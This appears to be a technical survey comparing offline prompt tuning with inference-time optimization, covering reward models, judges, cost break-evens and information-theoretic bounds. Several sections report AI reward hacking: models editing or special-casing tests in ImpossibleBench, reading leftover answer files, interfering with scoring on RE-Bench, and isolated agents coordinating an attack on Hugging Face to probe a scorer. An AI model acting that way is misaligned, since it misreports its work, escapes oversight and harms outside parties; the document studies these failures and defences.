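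Simple rules about form can also serve as scorers. Han and Kim's tuned prompts led a model to break its JSON requirement, and a check on each response could have caught this without knowing the correct answers.

Proof checkers such as Lean also work without an answer key, and they give a much stronger guarantee than tests because a verified proof covers every case, not just a sample. An answer key would be a worse scorer here, since comparing a new proof with a known one would reject valid proofs that use a different approach.

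A proof can pass Lean's check and still be useless if the formal statement is wrong, as with the faulty version of the Poincaré conjecture, so the risk depends mainly on who wrote the statement. If a user asks a question in ordinary language and a model translates it into Lean, nothing in the loop checks the translation. Offline tuning regains its advantage here because a developer can have an expert write the formal statements for the training tasks.

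### Trained verifiers and process reward models

A verifier trained on solutions graded against known answers, as in the work that introduced GSM8K, can score solutions to live requests, where no answer key is available. Its score is a prediction based on the training solutions, so it doesn't prove that a new solution is correct.

Li and colleagues compared such scorers with majority voting, which uses no scorer and returns the most common final answer among several sampled solutions. They tested *outcome reward models*, which score a finished solution, and *process reward models*, which score each step of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems that two generators solved.

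| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 46 | 38 |
| Majority vote | 64 | 57 |
| Best-of-n, outcome reward model | 65 | 47 |
| Best-of-n, process reward model | 61 | 62 |
| CRISP, process reward model | 76 | 67 |

Best-of-n scored higher than a single solution in all four results, but lower than a plain vote in two of them. With Llama3.1-8B, best-of-n using the outcome reward model scored 10 points lower than voting.

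The reward models did worse than voting on easy questions and better on hard ones. On an easy question, most solutions agree on the right answer, so voting selects it. Best-of-n goes wrong if the scorer overrates a single bad solution. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared only a few times among the samples.

CRISP, Li and colleagues' method, adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, so one overrated solution counts for less. It also uses good partial solutions to guide the next round of attempts. The generators and reward models date from 2024, and stronger ones may behave differently. Any developer can still run the comparison with voting cheaply before paying for a reward model.

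Process reward models can fail in ways that average accuracy does not show. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two openly available models, Skywork's and Qwen's. Both score each of the n steps in a solution, giving r₁, …, r_n. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success at each step, so the paper used the last estimate, r_n, as the score of the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so the paper used the lowest score, min r_i, and one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

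They then altered existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as a developer would want. They also paired solutions with unrelated questions. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's barely moved. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's scores fell to nearly zero for some solutions and hardly changed for many others. Skywork's scores fell less overall.

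A high score from Qwen's model is therefore weak evidence that the solution answers the question. Best-of-n could select a neatly reasoned solution to a misread problem. The researchers also trained a small model on process reward scores alone, and it got nearly perfect scores but solved almost none of the problems. Training optimizes against a scorer much more strongly than choosing among a few outputs does, so that result is closer to a worst case for best-of-n than to a forecast.

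### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can score anything it can read, including essays, contracts and plans for which no test exists. A favorable verdict shows only that the judge found the output acceptable, and the judge's approval was a poor guide to quality in the essay experiment and in Wahi's contract system.

Measuring a judge's error rate requires outputs of known quality. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, produced these by writing coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so every passing run is a known case of cheating. The researchers gave the records of these runs to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 and counted how many the judges flagged.

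On short, self-contained problems, the judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating. On tasks based on SWE-bench, where the code belongs to a large project, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One judge missed a case in which the model justified its change as keeping the program compatible with older code, which sounded reasonable but contradicted the task. Newer judges may catch more, but these did much worse on the long tasks, which people would find hardest to check themselves.

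The judges also flagged some runs on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. The researchers read a sample of these runs and found that most were real cheating, so the number of flags is only an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

### Three degrees of access

The harm a scorer's errors can do also depends on how much access the system has to the scorer. In best-of-n, the scorer only filters outputs, while in a refinement loop the generator also receives the scorer's results. With the most access, the system can read the scorer itself and sometimes change it. Coding agents often have this access because the tests are files in the same project as the code.

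A system that can read the tests can work out what will pass before its first attempt. If it can also change the tests, it can get a high score whatever the quality of its output.

Systems can get this access by accident. Wahi's agents found the expected answers in files left over from earlier evaluations. Wu and colleagues describe a much older case, an evaluation of automatic repairs to the PHP programming language in which the repaired version was part of the system that judged its tests.

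In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reported deliberate cheating in its tests on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary of the report, models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by interfering with the scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats these cases as examples from particular tasks and setups and cautions against reading them as estimates of how common the behavior is.

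### What changes when the tests are hidden

ImpossibleBench compares the degrees of access on the same tasks. It uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has two impossible versions. One changes the expected result of a single test, so a correct program fails it. The other keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any version whose tests passed with the developers' own fix or with no change to the code.

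The instructions told the models to follow the written task, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. By default, the models could read and edit the test files and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

Under these conditions, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed three of the 103 LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test (2.9%). More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

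Prompt wording had a large effect on cheating in the shorter problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks under a looser prompt and on 1% under the strictest one. On SWE-bench, a looser prompt raised its cheating rate only from 54% to 66%. A developer could find the stricter wording by offline tuning only if the metric penalized cheating, because scores on the original problems did not differ significantly across the four prompts.

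Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, partly because a model that can't see a test has little chance of guessing the wrong answer needed to pass it. The result is therefore better evidence of how much opportunity the models had to cheat than of how inclined they were to do so. It still matters for deployment, where the aim is to keep exploits out of the output. But hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, because the models had been using the tests to solve those tasks legitimately.

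Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them and restored that honest performance. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. A model could still cheat by writing a program to suit the particular tests it had read.

Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions and returning a verdict on each raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. How the gain compares with the harm depends on how often real tests are wrong. If 2% of a developer's tasks had contradictory tests, feedback would add about 2.9 passes and 0.1 cases of cheating per hundred tasks. That looks like a good trade, although some of the extra passes would be wrong patches that weak tests accept, and the cheating would be hard to spot among the successes.

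A simpler safeguard was to let models stop and ask a person for help. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. All these rates come from tasks that models can pass only by cheating, so they don't show how often the same models would cheat on ordinary work.

A system can target a scorer it can't see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation in July 2026 found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked.

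Developers can also keep part of the scorer out of reach and use it as a check. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives an agent a folder with the problem, a solution file, a testing script and some of the test cases, all of which it can edit. The benchmark holds back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is worth inspecting, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that this pattern alone is not evidence of reward hacking, because a genuine attempt can have a bug that the visible tests miss.

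A deployed system can do the same with whatever tests it has. Wu and colleagues specify that, for the check to be independent, the system must withhold the content and results of the reserved tests until it has chosen its output. If a reserved test fails and the system tries again, that test has become part of the search.

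## Accuracy and cost when both methods are tried on the same tasks

Most measured gains from prompt tuning and from inference-time optimization come from different tasks and models, so comparing the numbers reveals little about the methods. GEPA is a partial exception because Agrawal and colleagues have used the algorithm for both.

### GEPA as an inference-time search

GEPA normally learns from one set of tasks and selects prompts on another. Agrawal and colleagues turned it into an inference-time search by using the tasks they wanted to solve as both sets. The loop stays the same, but overfitting is now the aim because the prompts only need to work on these tasks. GEPA can also apply a lesson from one task to the others.

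The tasks were to write *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a specialized chip. One experiment used NPUEval, a benchmark for a recent AMD processor, and scored each kernel on vector utilization, which reflects how fully it uses the chip's ability to process many numbers in one step. An agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote a kernel, received compiler errors and performance measurements, and tried again, up to ten times, with only the best kernel counted.

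| Method | Mean vector utilization |
|---|---|
| Agent with its plain prompt | 4.25% |
| Agent that also retrieves passages from technical manuals | 16.33% |
| The same, with MIPROv2 added | 19.03% |
| GEPA's search over the tasks, without retrieval by the agent | 30.52% |
| One GEPA prompt reused on every task, without retrieval by the agent | 26.85% |

GEPA also used the manuals, but at a different point. When a kernel failed, the feedback function could look up the relevant section and pass it to the model that rewrites the prompt. The reused prompt therefore contained some of the manuals' advice as fixed text, and it beat live retrieval by more than ten points. The researchers also stored every output. Running the same prompt again returned the same kernel, so the gains came from changing the prompt and not from getting a better kernel by chance on a repeated run.

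The reused prompt kept 86% of the search's gain over the plain agent. However, the agent with the reused prompt still received compiler errors and measurements and had ten attempts at each kernel. Both arms therefore had a scorer at inference time, so the experiment can't show that a frozen prompt nearly matches live scoring. GEPA had also written the prompt while working on these same kernels, and Agrawal and colleagues report no results on unseen ones. GEPA's search made more attempts because it ran the ten-attempt agent under many prompts, so some of its advantage may be what any system would gain from more attempts.

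A better test would hold out some kernels, give every arm the same number of attempts, and switch the tuned prompt and the live feedback on and off separately. Agrawal and colleagues call their results early and say they need systematic study.

GEPA was also run on 35 tasks from KernelBench, which asks for kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The agent could revise each kernel up to five times. With GPT-4o's original prompt, almost none of the kernels ran faster than PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. The share rose above 20% as GEPA's search budget grew. The experiment did not test reusing a tuned prompt, so it shows only that the search works.

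### Sharing lessons between tasks

In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal and colleagues made this kind of search a separate mode called *multi-task search*. All the tasks share one pool of candidates, and each task keeps the candidate that works best for it. With GPT-5 and 31 KernelBench operations, 87% of the kernels matched or beat PyTorch and 25% were at least 20% faster. The improvement over the GPT-4o experiment can't be attributed to the new mode, because the model, the tasks and the search all differ.

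One experiment measured what sharing adds by solving ten of the problems separately, with the same budget per problem. The shared search did better, but the ten problems were the ones on which it had done best, and some of those successes were probably luck that a fresh run would not repeat. The comparison therefore favors the shared search by an unknown amount.

Sharing a search across tasks can also worsen results. When the task was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, a search on that problem alone reached 2.6360. A joint search over seven versions with different numbers of circles reached 2.6313, and one over eleven versions reached 2.5973. The best arrangement changes unpredictably with the number of circles, so searching the other versions didn't help. Similarly, a frozen prompt helps later requests only if they have something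 in common with the training tasks.

### TextGrad's two modes

TextGrad can also do both offline prompt tuning, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call *prompt optimization*, and *instance optimization*, their term for revising the solution to a single question.

| What TextGrad revised | Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | GPT-3.5 | Counting objects | 77.8% | 91.9% |
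| The prompt | GPT-3.5 | Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| The prompt | GPT-3.5 | Grade-school math | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| Each solution | GPT-4o | Expert-written science questions (GPQA) | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Each solution | GPT-4o | College physics | 91.2% | 95.1% |
| Each solution | GPT-4o | Machine learning questions | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Each solution | GPT-4o | Hard LeetCode problems | 23% | 36% |

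The two halves of the table use different tasks and models, but the solution results show how much the gain depends on the scorer. On LeetCode, where the system could run a few tests, the gain was 13 points. Reflexion, with the same five rounds and a worked example, reached 31%. On the three sets of multiple-choice questions, where the only feedback was GPT-4o's own criticism, the gains were three to four points.

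Even those smaller gains may not come from the criticism. The system revised each answer three times and then took a majority vote over all the versions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with a single answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vote over several independent answers would have done as well.

Inference-time optimization needs extra model calls for every question, whereas prompt tuning needs them only in advance. In each round of revision, GPT-4o criticizes the solution, turns the criticism into advice and rewrites the solution, so three rounds take about ten calls per question. Tuning the prompt for counting objects took 36 runs on training examples and 12 passes over 100 validation examples, or about 1,240 runs of GPT-3.5, plus GPT-4o's feedback. After that, GPT-3.5 answered each question in one call. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as the practical appeal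 of prompt optimization, since a developer needs the stronger model only for tuning.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that textual-gradient methods often improve performance, but that the analogy with numerical gradients doesn't accurately explain how they behave. Using the same code for offline prompt tuning and inference-time optimization is therefore no reason to expect similar gains from both.

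### Equal samples, unequal compute

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 hold the number of samples equal more often than the total cost, and they usually leave out tuned prompts. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using eight starting solutions to a math problem: taking a majority vote, returning the solution that a reward model rated highest, and revising all eight before voting. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

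| Generator | One solution | Vote of 8 | Best-of-8 | Revise 8, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

Revision was more accurate than a plain vote with every generator, but it used far more compute. In each of four rounds per solution, the model continued the reasoning, criticized it and corrected it. This took 104 calls per problem, compared with eight for the vote. A comparison at equal compute would need a vote over about a hundred solutions. Bilal and colleagues argue that such a vote would add little because extra samples mostly repeat earlier reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, the average number of distinct lines of reasoning rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32.

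Qwen2.5-1.5B's criticism of its own solutions contributed little. Without it, the model still solved 55.6% of the problems, so most of the 28.6-point gain over voting came from repeatedly rewriting the solutions.

The reward model beat the vote by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. Li and colleagues had found similarly small gains over voting for most generators.

### Why the best prompt depends on n

A developer can tune a prompt first and then add best-of-n or voting, but the best prompt for one sample may not be the best for several. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prompts and two questions. Prompt 1 gets the first question right 40% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Prompt 2 gets each right 62% of the time. With one sample per question, Prompt 1 has the higher average accuracy,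 65% compared with 62%.

When the system draws ten answers and returns the majority, splitting ties evenly, Prompt 1's success rate on the first question falls from 40% to 27%, because most of its answers are wrong and so the majority usually is too. On the second question, its success rate rises only from 90% to almost 100%, because it was already high. Its average is 63%. Prompt 2 is right more than half the time on both questions, so voting raises its average to 77%.

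The example assumes that the wrong answers all agree. If they were scattered, a correct answer with 40% of the votes would often win, and voting would not hurt Prompt 1 in this way. But something similar happens with best-of-n, even with a perfect scorer. If one draw succeeds with probability θ, the best of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. This curve flattens as θ grows, so extra draws help most where the prompt is weak and add little where it is already strong. With only two draws, Prompt 1 averages 0.82 and Prompt 2 averages 0.86, so their order has already reversed.

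Tuning a prompt on single samples is safe when the score from several samples is a linear function of the score from one, which isn't generally true of voting or best-of-n. When Mahmud and colleagues tested three hand-written prompts with Llama-3.3-70B on 300 math questions, using votes of up to 16 samples, the prompt that did best with few votes fell behind another as the number of votes grew.

IAPO treats each combination of a prompt and a value of n as one option and looks for the one with the highest reward minus sampling cost. Its search spends a fixed budget over several rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each round. It needs fewer samples because it reuses them. For example, 32 outputs from one prompt also provide four independent trials of best-of-8.

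Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, two of them synthetic, with 20 to 48 prompts per task and n up to 32. Choosing the prompt and n together did up to 50% better than tuning a prompt for single samples, and up to 25% better than a close approximation to tuning the prompt first and then choosing n. The search found good combinations with as few as 5,000 model calls.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing a frozen prompt alone with a frozen prompt plus selection at inference time. The percentages are the largest gains observed, and they come from simulations that redraw stored outputs. For the two real tasks that used best-of-n, the reward models that picked the outputs also graded them, so any reward hacking would have counted as improvement. The two real reasoning tasks were graded against correct answers, but the system used voting there, with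 no scorer at inference time. So none of the four tasks shows how much a live scorer raises true reward.

### When tuning pays for itself

The cost side is easier to estimate. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, GEPA used 6,871 rollouts to tune its prompts, and the finished system then runs once per request. Best-of-8 needs no tuning but runs eight times per request, which is seven more. If B is the number of tuning rollouts, the costs are equal after

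B / (n − 1) = 6,871 / 7 ≈ 982 requests

Below that number of requests, best-of-8 uses fewer total rollouts than prompt tuning, and above it best-of-8 uses more. The break-even point is 459 requests with best-of-16 and 6,871 with best-of-2. GEPA's other runs on the same model used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, which puts the break-even with best-of-8 between about 263 and 1,008 requests. Many deployed systems would quickly handle more requests than that, but a research team with thirty hard problems would not.

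This arithmetic compares costs and takes no account of accuracy, and Agrawal and colleagues did not run best-of-8 on HotpotQA.

The calculation also leaves out the compute used for scoring. A short unit test uses almost none, but a reward model can use more than the generator. Bilal and colleagues estimate compute as proportional to a model's size times the number of tokens it handles. Their reward model has 32 billion parameters, so scoring a solution from an 8-billion-parameter generator takes about four times as much compute as writing it. Best-of-8 would then use as much compute as 40 plain runs, and tuning would save compute overall after about 176 requests.

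With a pass/fail test, a system doesn't have to draw all eight outputs. It can stop at the first program that passes without losing accuracy. If half of the programs pass, it draws two on average, and the break-even point rises to about 6,900 requests. However, the user has to wait while the attempts run one after another.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) does something similar with a trained verifier, which scores two answers and triggers more only if it rates both as wrong. This was more accurate than majority voting with few samples and similarly accurate with many, while voting used up to three times as many tokens. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) accounts separately for the compute used by generation, reward scoring and a more compute-intensive final check, and argues that the best split of a budget among them varies by request. Always sampling eight answers is therefore a rather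 wasteful form of inference-time optimization.

Tuning can also be done with fewer rollouts. GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the full validation set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests variants that do this 20 times instead of 30, and reports that the best result came from one of these variants in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark. That count uses whichever variant did best each time, so a developer who chose one in advance might do less well. If tuning consisted only of validation, the reduction from 30 to 20 would lower the break-even from 982 requests to about 655.

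The estimate leaves out the calls that rewrite the prompt, but these add little to the cost. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal and colleagues found that whole optimization runs cost between $1 and $144.70, with most of the money spent on evaluation. A second tuning run, perhaps after a change of model, would have a larger effect, because it doubles the break-even point.

The tuned system may cost more or less per request than the original. GEPA's longer prompts cost more to process, and if they made each run 50% more expensive, the break-even would rise to about 1,057 requests. But tuned text can also save work. Agrawal and colleagues tuned written instructions for a coding agent working on one software project. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks completed rose from 79.3% to 98.3%, and the agent took 47% less time to resolve them.

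Offline tuning can also add a scorer to the deployed system. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues let the search rewrite an entire agent for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples. The starting agent was ten lines long and called Gemini 3 Flash once. The final agent had more than 300 lines. It guesses the rule, writes code for it, runs the code to check it, and tries up to twice to fix errors before falling back on a direct answer.

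Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 32.5% to 89.5%. The run cost $144.70, more than any other run in the paper, and the resulting agent can make several calls per puzzle, while the original made one. The developer pays for both the search and the extra calls, so this agent may never become cheaper than best-of-n, however many puzzles it solves.

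## How much the scorer shapes each output

Information theory can put a limit on how much a scorer influences a particular output, measured in nats, as KL divergence is here. Rollout counts measure the compute needed to use the scorer and accuracy measures how much it improves results, but neither measures this influence.

*Mutual information* is the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. If a developer uses scores to choose between two prompts, the choice reveals at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, about the scores. Measuring information about a scorer requires some uncertainty about the scorer itself, such as which inputs or expected results its test suite might have contained.

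### Fifty prompts and sixteen programs

Suppose a developer writes K prompts without seeing any scores, then scores them all and deploys the winner. The scores affect the system's outputs only through the choice of prompt, and a choice among K options carries at most ln K nats. By the *data-processing inequality* from information theory, if A affects C only through B, then C contains no more information about A than B does. All the outputs together therefore carry at most ln K nats about the metric, however many requests the system handles.

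Best-of-n computes new scores on every run. The KL divergence of its output distribution from the generator's is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, and each output can carry at most that much information about the scorer. This information equals the average divergence of the output distribution under one scorer from the output distribution averaged over all possible scorers. Measuring the divergence from the generator's distribution instead can't give a smaller average.

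With 50 prompts and best-of-16, the two ceilings are:

Frozen prompt: ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats, shared by all runs

Best-of-16: ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats on each run

Over 10,000 runs, the frozen prompt can bring in at most about 4 nats in total, or 0.0004 nats per run, while best-of-16 could bring in about 18,000 nats in total. Three runs of best-of-16 are enough to exceed the prompt's total.

Both figures are upper bounds, and real systems can fall well below them. The prompt choice reaches 3.9 nats only if each of the 50 prompts was equally likely to win. If one prompt is far better than the rest under any plausible metric, it is almost certain to win, so its selection carries very little information.

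Best-of-16 gets close to its maximum KL divergence when scores don't tie and the generator rarely produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that, without ties, the shortfall is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. If no program has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the shortfall at n = 16 is less than 0.005 nats. With a pass/fail test that half of the programs pass, however, the maximum is 0.69 nats per run.

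The total for 10,000 runs also assumes that each request adds new information about the scorer, as it does when every request has its own examples. A scorer that applies one simple rule, such as preferring shorter programs, adds little information after the first few runs, even though it affects the choice in every run.

### What the information does to the scores

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connected this kind of information to the winner's curse. They studied analysts who look at data before deciding which result to report. If T is the reported result and each candidate result has random error of typical size σ, the average overestimate is at most

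σ √(2 I)

where I is the mutual information between the choice of T and the errors in the results. Real differences between the options don't count toward I, because they would reappear in a new set of data. Since I is at most ln K, the overestimate is at most σ √(2 ln K).

This bound gives a quick check on a prompt search. For a score averaged over N pass/fail tasks, σ is at most 1/(2√N). With 20 prompts and 45 validation tasks, the overestimate is therefore at most 18 percentage points, compared with about 14 in the earlier example of twenty equally good prompts. With 300 tasks, the bound falls to 7 points and the overestimate in that example to about 5.

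The bound also applies to best-of-n, with outputs as the options and the scorer's error as σ. For 16 outputs and an error of 1, the bound on the overestimate is 2.35, compared with an overestimate of about 1.25 in the earlier example where quality and error varied equally. Prompt tuning overestimates the winning prompt once, before release, while best-of-n overestimates the winning output on every request.

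Russo and Zou simulated choosing among 1,000 options, one of them truly better than the rest. As its advantage grew from 1 to 4 standard deviations, both the information used in selecting an option and the overestimate of the selected option's value shrank. A small validation set is therefore less of a risk for a developer choosing between prompts of very different quality than for one choosing between fifty nearly identical ones.

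Adding randomness to the choice also limits the information. If the developer picks at random from the best five of 50 prompts, the ceiling falls from 3.9 nats to ln(50/5), or 2.3 nats. Russo and Zou also tested a choice with exponential weights, the same rule as in soft best-of-n. It produced much smaller overestimates than taking the top scores, but it found fewer of the truly good options when they were only moderately better than the others.

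*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) extended the approach from choosing a result to learning in general. It bounds the gap between an algorithm's performance on its training data and on new data in terms of the mutual information between the training data and the algorithm's output, which for a prompt optimizer is the prompt.

### When feedback shapes the wording

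The ln K ceiling assumes that the developer wrote all the prompts before any scoring. MIPROv2 comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since it writes its instructions before the search. With about 105,000 combinations of instructions and examples for two modules, its final choice carries at most 11.6 nats of information. But MIPROv2 also uses the metric to decide which worked examples to keep, and the ceiling does not count the information from that step.

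GEPA writes each new prompt in response to feedback instead of choosing from a fixed list, so the metric affects the wording as well as the choice. Russo and Zou showed that in this situation, information adds up over the rounds. Suppose each new prompt depended only on earlier prompts' average scores on 300 pass/fail validation tasks. An average can take 301 values, so each round could add at most 5.7 nats, and 50 rounds could add at most 285. Written explanations can add far more. The possible error can also grow faster, with the square root of the number of rounds rather than the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, as it does with a fixed list.

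A prompt's length also limits how much information it can carry. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A prompt of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens is one of V^L possibilities, so it carries at most L ln V nats. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 10.8 nats. A 500-token prompt could hold up to 5,400 nats, and best-of-16 would need about 2,950 runs to match that.

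This is a very loose ceiling, because most strings of tokens are gibberish that no optimizer would return. Akinwande and colleagues get a tighter one by asking how surprising the prompt is to a language model that has not seen the training data. The KL divergence from the model's distribution to a single chosen prompt is the negative logarithm of that prompt's probability:

KL = −ln P(prompt)

Averaged over the metrics a developer might have used, this quantity is also an upper limit on the information in the prompt.

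*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* reports the surprise of prompts that detect hate speech, measured after the language model had read a short text naming the task. "Is this hate speech?" had a surprise of 17 nats. A search for accuracy alone produced a longer question, which listed race, religion and other characteristics and asked about intent to cause harm. Its surprise was 83 nats, which is about 21 times the maximum from choosing among 50 prompts and equals the maximum from 45 runs of best-of-16. For a system that handles only a few dozen requests, a prompt written in response to feedback could therefore carry more information about the metric than best-of-16 would.

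The longer question had a lower error rate on the training examples (8.7% compared with 13.1%) but a higher one on the test examples (14.1% compared with 11.2%). Some of the extra information may therefore have been noise, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

Akinwande and colleagues used the surprise measure to explain why tuned prompts often overfit so little. For a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 32%, within 6 percentage points of the actual test error. A guarantee this tight requires a lot of data. With 150 to 300 examples, the best guarantee in the hate speech experiment was an error rate of at most 47%, while the actual rate was 11%.

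### A little information can have a large effect

The scorer can have a large effect on the outputs even when it contributes little information in total. Suppose a developer uses a metric to choose between two prompts, and the generator solves 90% of requests with the first and 10% with the second. The metric contributes at most 0.69 nats in total. But on every run, the outputs under one prompt are 1.76 nats from those under the other, which is nearly as far as best-of-16 can move them. Because every run reflects the same choice of prompt, the total effect grows with the number of runs while the information stays fixed.

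Claude Code shows how much a short instruction can matter. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session, to make the model less wordy. The line, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, except for tasks that need more detail. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop in quality for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

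Anthropic attributes the harm to the line combined with other prompt changes, and removed the line on April 20. No published account suggests that an optimizer chose the line, so this isn't a case of reward hacking. The internal tests could provide at most a pass or fail result for the decision to ship it, and the line then affected sessions on three models for four days. The prompt that Agrawal and colleagues found by running GEPA in reverse did far more damage.

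A flaw in a frozen prompt also tends to affect many requests at once. In the earlier example, one output in a thousand has a flaw that scores very highly, so best-of-16 returns a flawed output on 1.6% of runs, or about 160 of 10,000. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt search has a 1.6% chance of picking a prompt that causes the flaw every time. The expected number of flawed outputs is the same, but either all the outputs are flawed or none are. If all are flawed, a developer who samples ten will notice and can restore the old prompt. The 160 scattered failures are harder to find, and they continue until somebody repairs the scorer or reduces n.

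### Distance and the proxy gap

Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* puts training, selection and prompt revision into one mathematical framework. The single-author preprint includes a small numerical model but no experiments with language models.

Wahi defines the *proxy gap* as the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. Suppose the scorer's error on an output (its proxy reward minus its true reward) always falls within a range of width M. Then, for any of the three methods,

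change in proxy gap ≤ M √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence of the system's outputs from the original model's, averaged over requests. The proof takes two steps. When one distribution replaces another, the average of a quantity with range M changes by at most M times their *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. *Pinsker's inequality* then states that this distance is at most √(KL / 2).

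For best-of-2, the KL divergence is at most 0.19 nats, so selection can add at most 0.31 M to the proxy gap. For best-of-16, the limit is 0.96 M. From n = 20 onward the bound exceeds M, which is the most any system could change the gap, so the bound is informative only when n is small. It limits how far the score can drift from quality but does not guarantee that quality improves.

A developer can't use ln K in this formula, which requires the distance the outputs moved. In the example with two prompts, choosing the second instead of the first could add up to 0.94 M, although the choice carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the metric. Wahi makes a similar point about limits on a prompt's length or on the number of edits. These limits control the text, but the same number of edited words can change the outputs a great deal or hardly at all. A limit on edits per round doesn't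 even control the total change to the text, because small edits can add up over many rounds. He recommends recording the total change to the prompt and measuring how the outputs shift on a separate set of requests.

A method that can move the outputs farther can be less dangerous, as an example from Wahi shows. A model produces three outputs with equal probability, and all three are worthless. A faulty scorer gives the second output a score of 1 and the others 0, so the original model has a proxy gap of 1/3. Method A can leave the model alone or change the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Method B can leave it alone or change them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267.

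Method A can move the outputs by 0.28 nats, and method B by only 0.013. But A's move takes probability away from the overrated output, so its gap can be no larger than the original 1/3. B's move adds probability to that output and raises the gap to 0.4. True reward is zero throughout, so the example involves only the gap, with no loss of quality.

Two methods can be firmly ranked by their worst cases when one can produce every output distribution that the other can. The more general method's worst case is then at least as bad. Training a model's weights might be more general than prompting in this sense, but Wahi notes that this has to be shown for the particular model and prompts. Even then, a search over the larger set of distributions may never find the worst case.

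### Five outputs and two faulty scorers

Wahi's numerical model illustrates the role of the scorer's errors with a generator that has only five possible outputs and two scorers that misjudge them in different ways.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
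| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A is fairly accurate on the common outputs but badly overrates the two rarest. Scorer B is accurate on every output except the most common one, which is worthless yet gets the top score.

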